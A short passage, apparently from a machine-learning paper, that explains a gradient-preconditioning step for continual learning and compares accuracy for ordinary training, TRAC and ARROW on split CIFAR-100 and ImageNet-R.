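where $C$ is the average of $g g^\top$ over the last 20 gradients, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. Directions that recent gradients have used heavily get shorter steps, and neglected ones get relatively longer steps. With $\alpha = 0.001$ and $\beta = 0.9$, a direction in which $C$ is 0.01 moves a tenth as far, for the same gradient, as one in which $C$ is zero.

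On CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks, ordinary training scored 66.5%, TRAC 73.3% and ARROW 73.5%. On ImageNet-R split into 40 tasks, all three scored between 36.9% and 37.6%.
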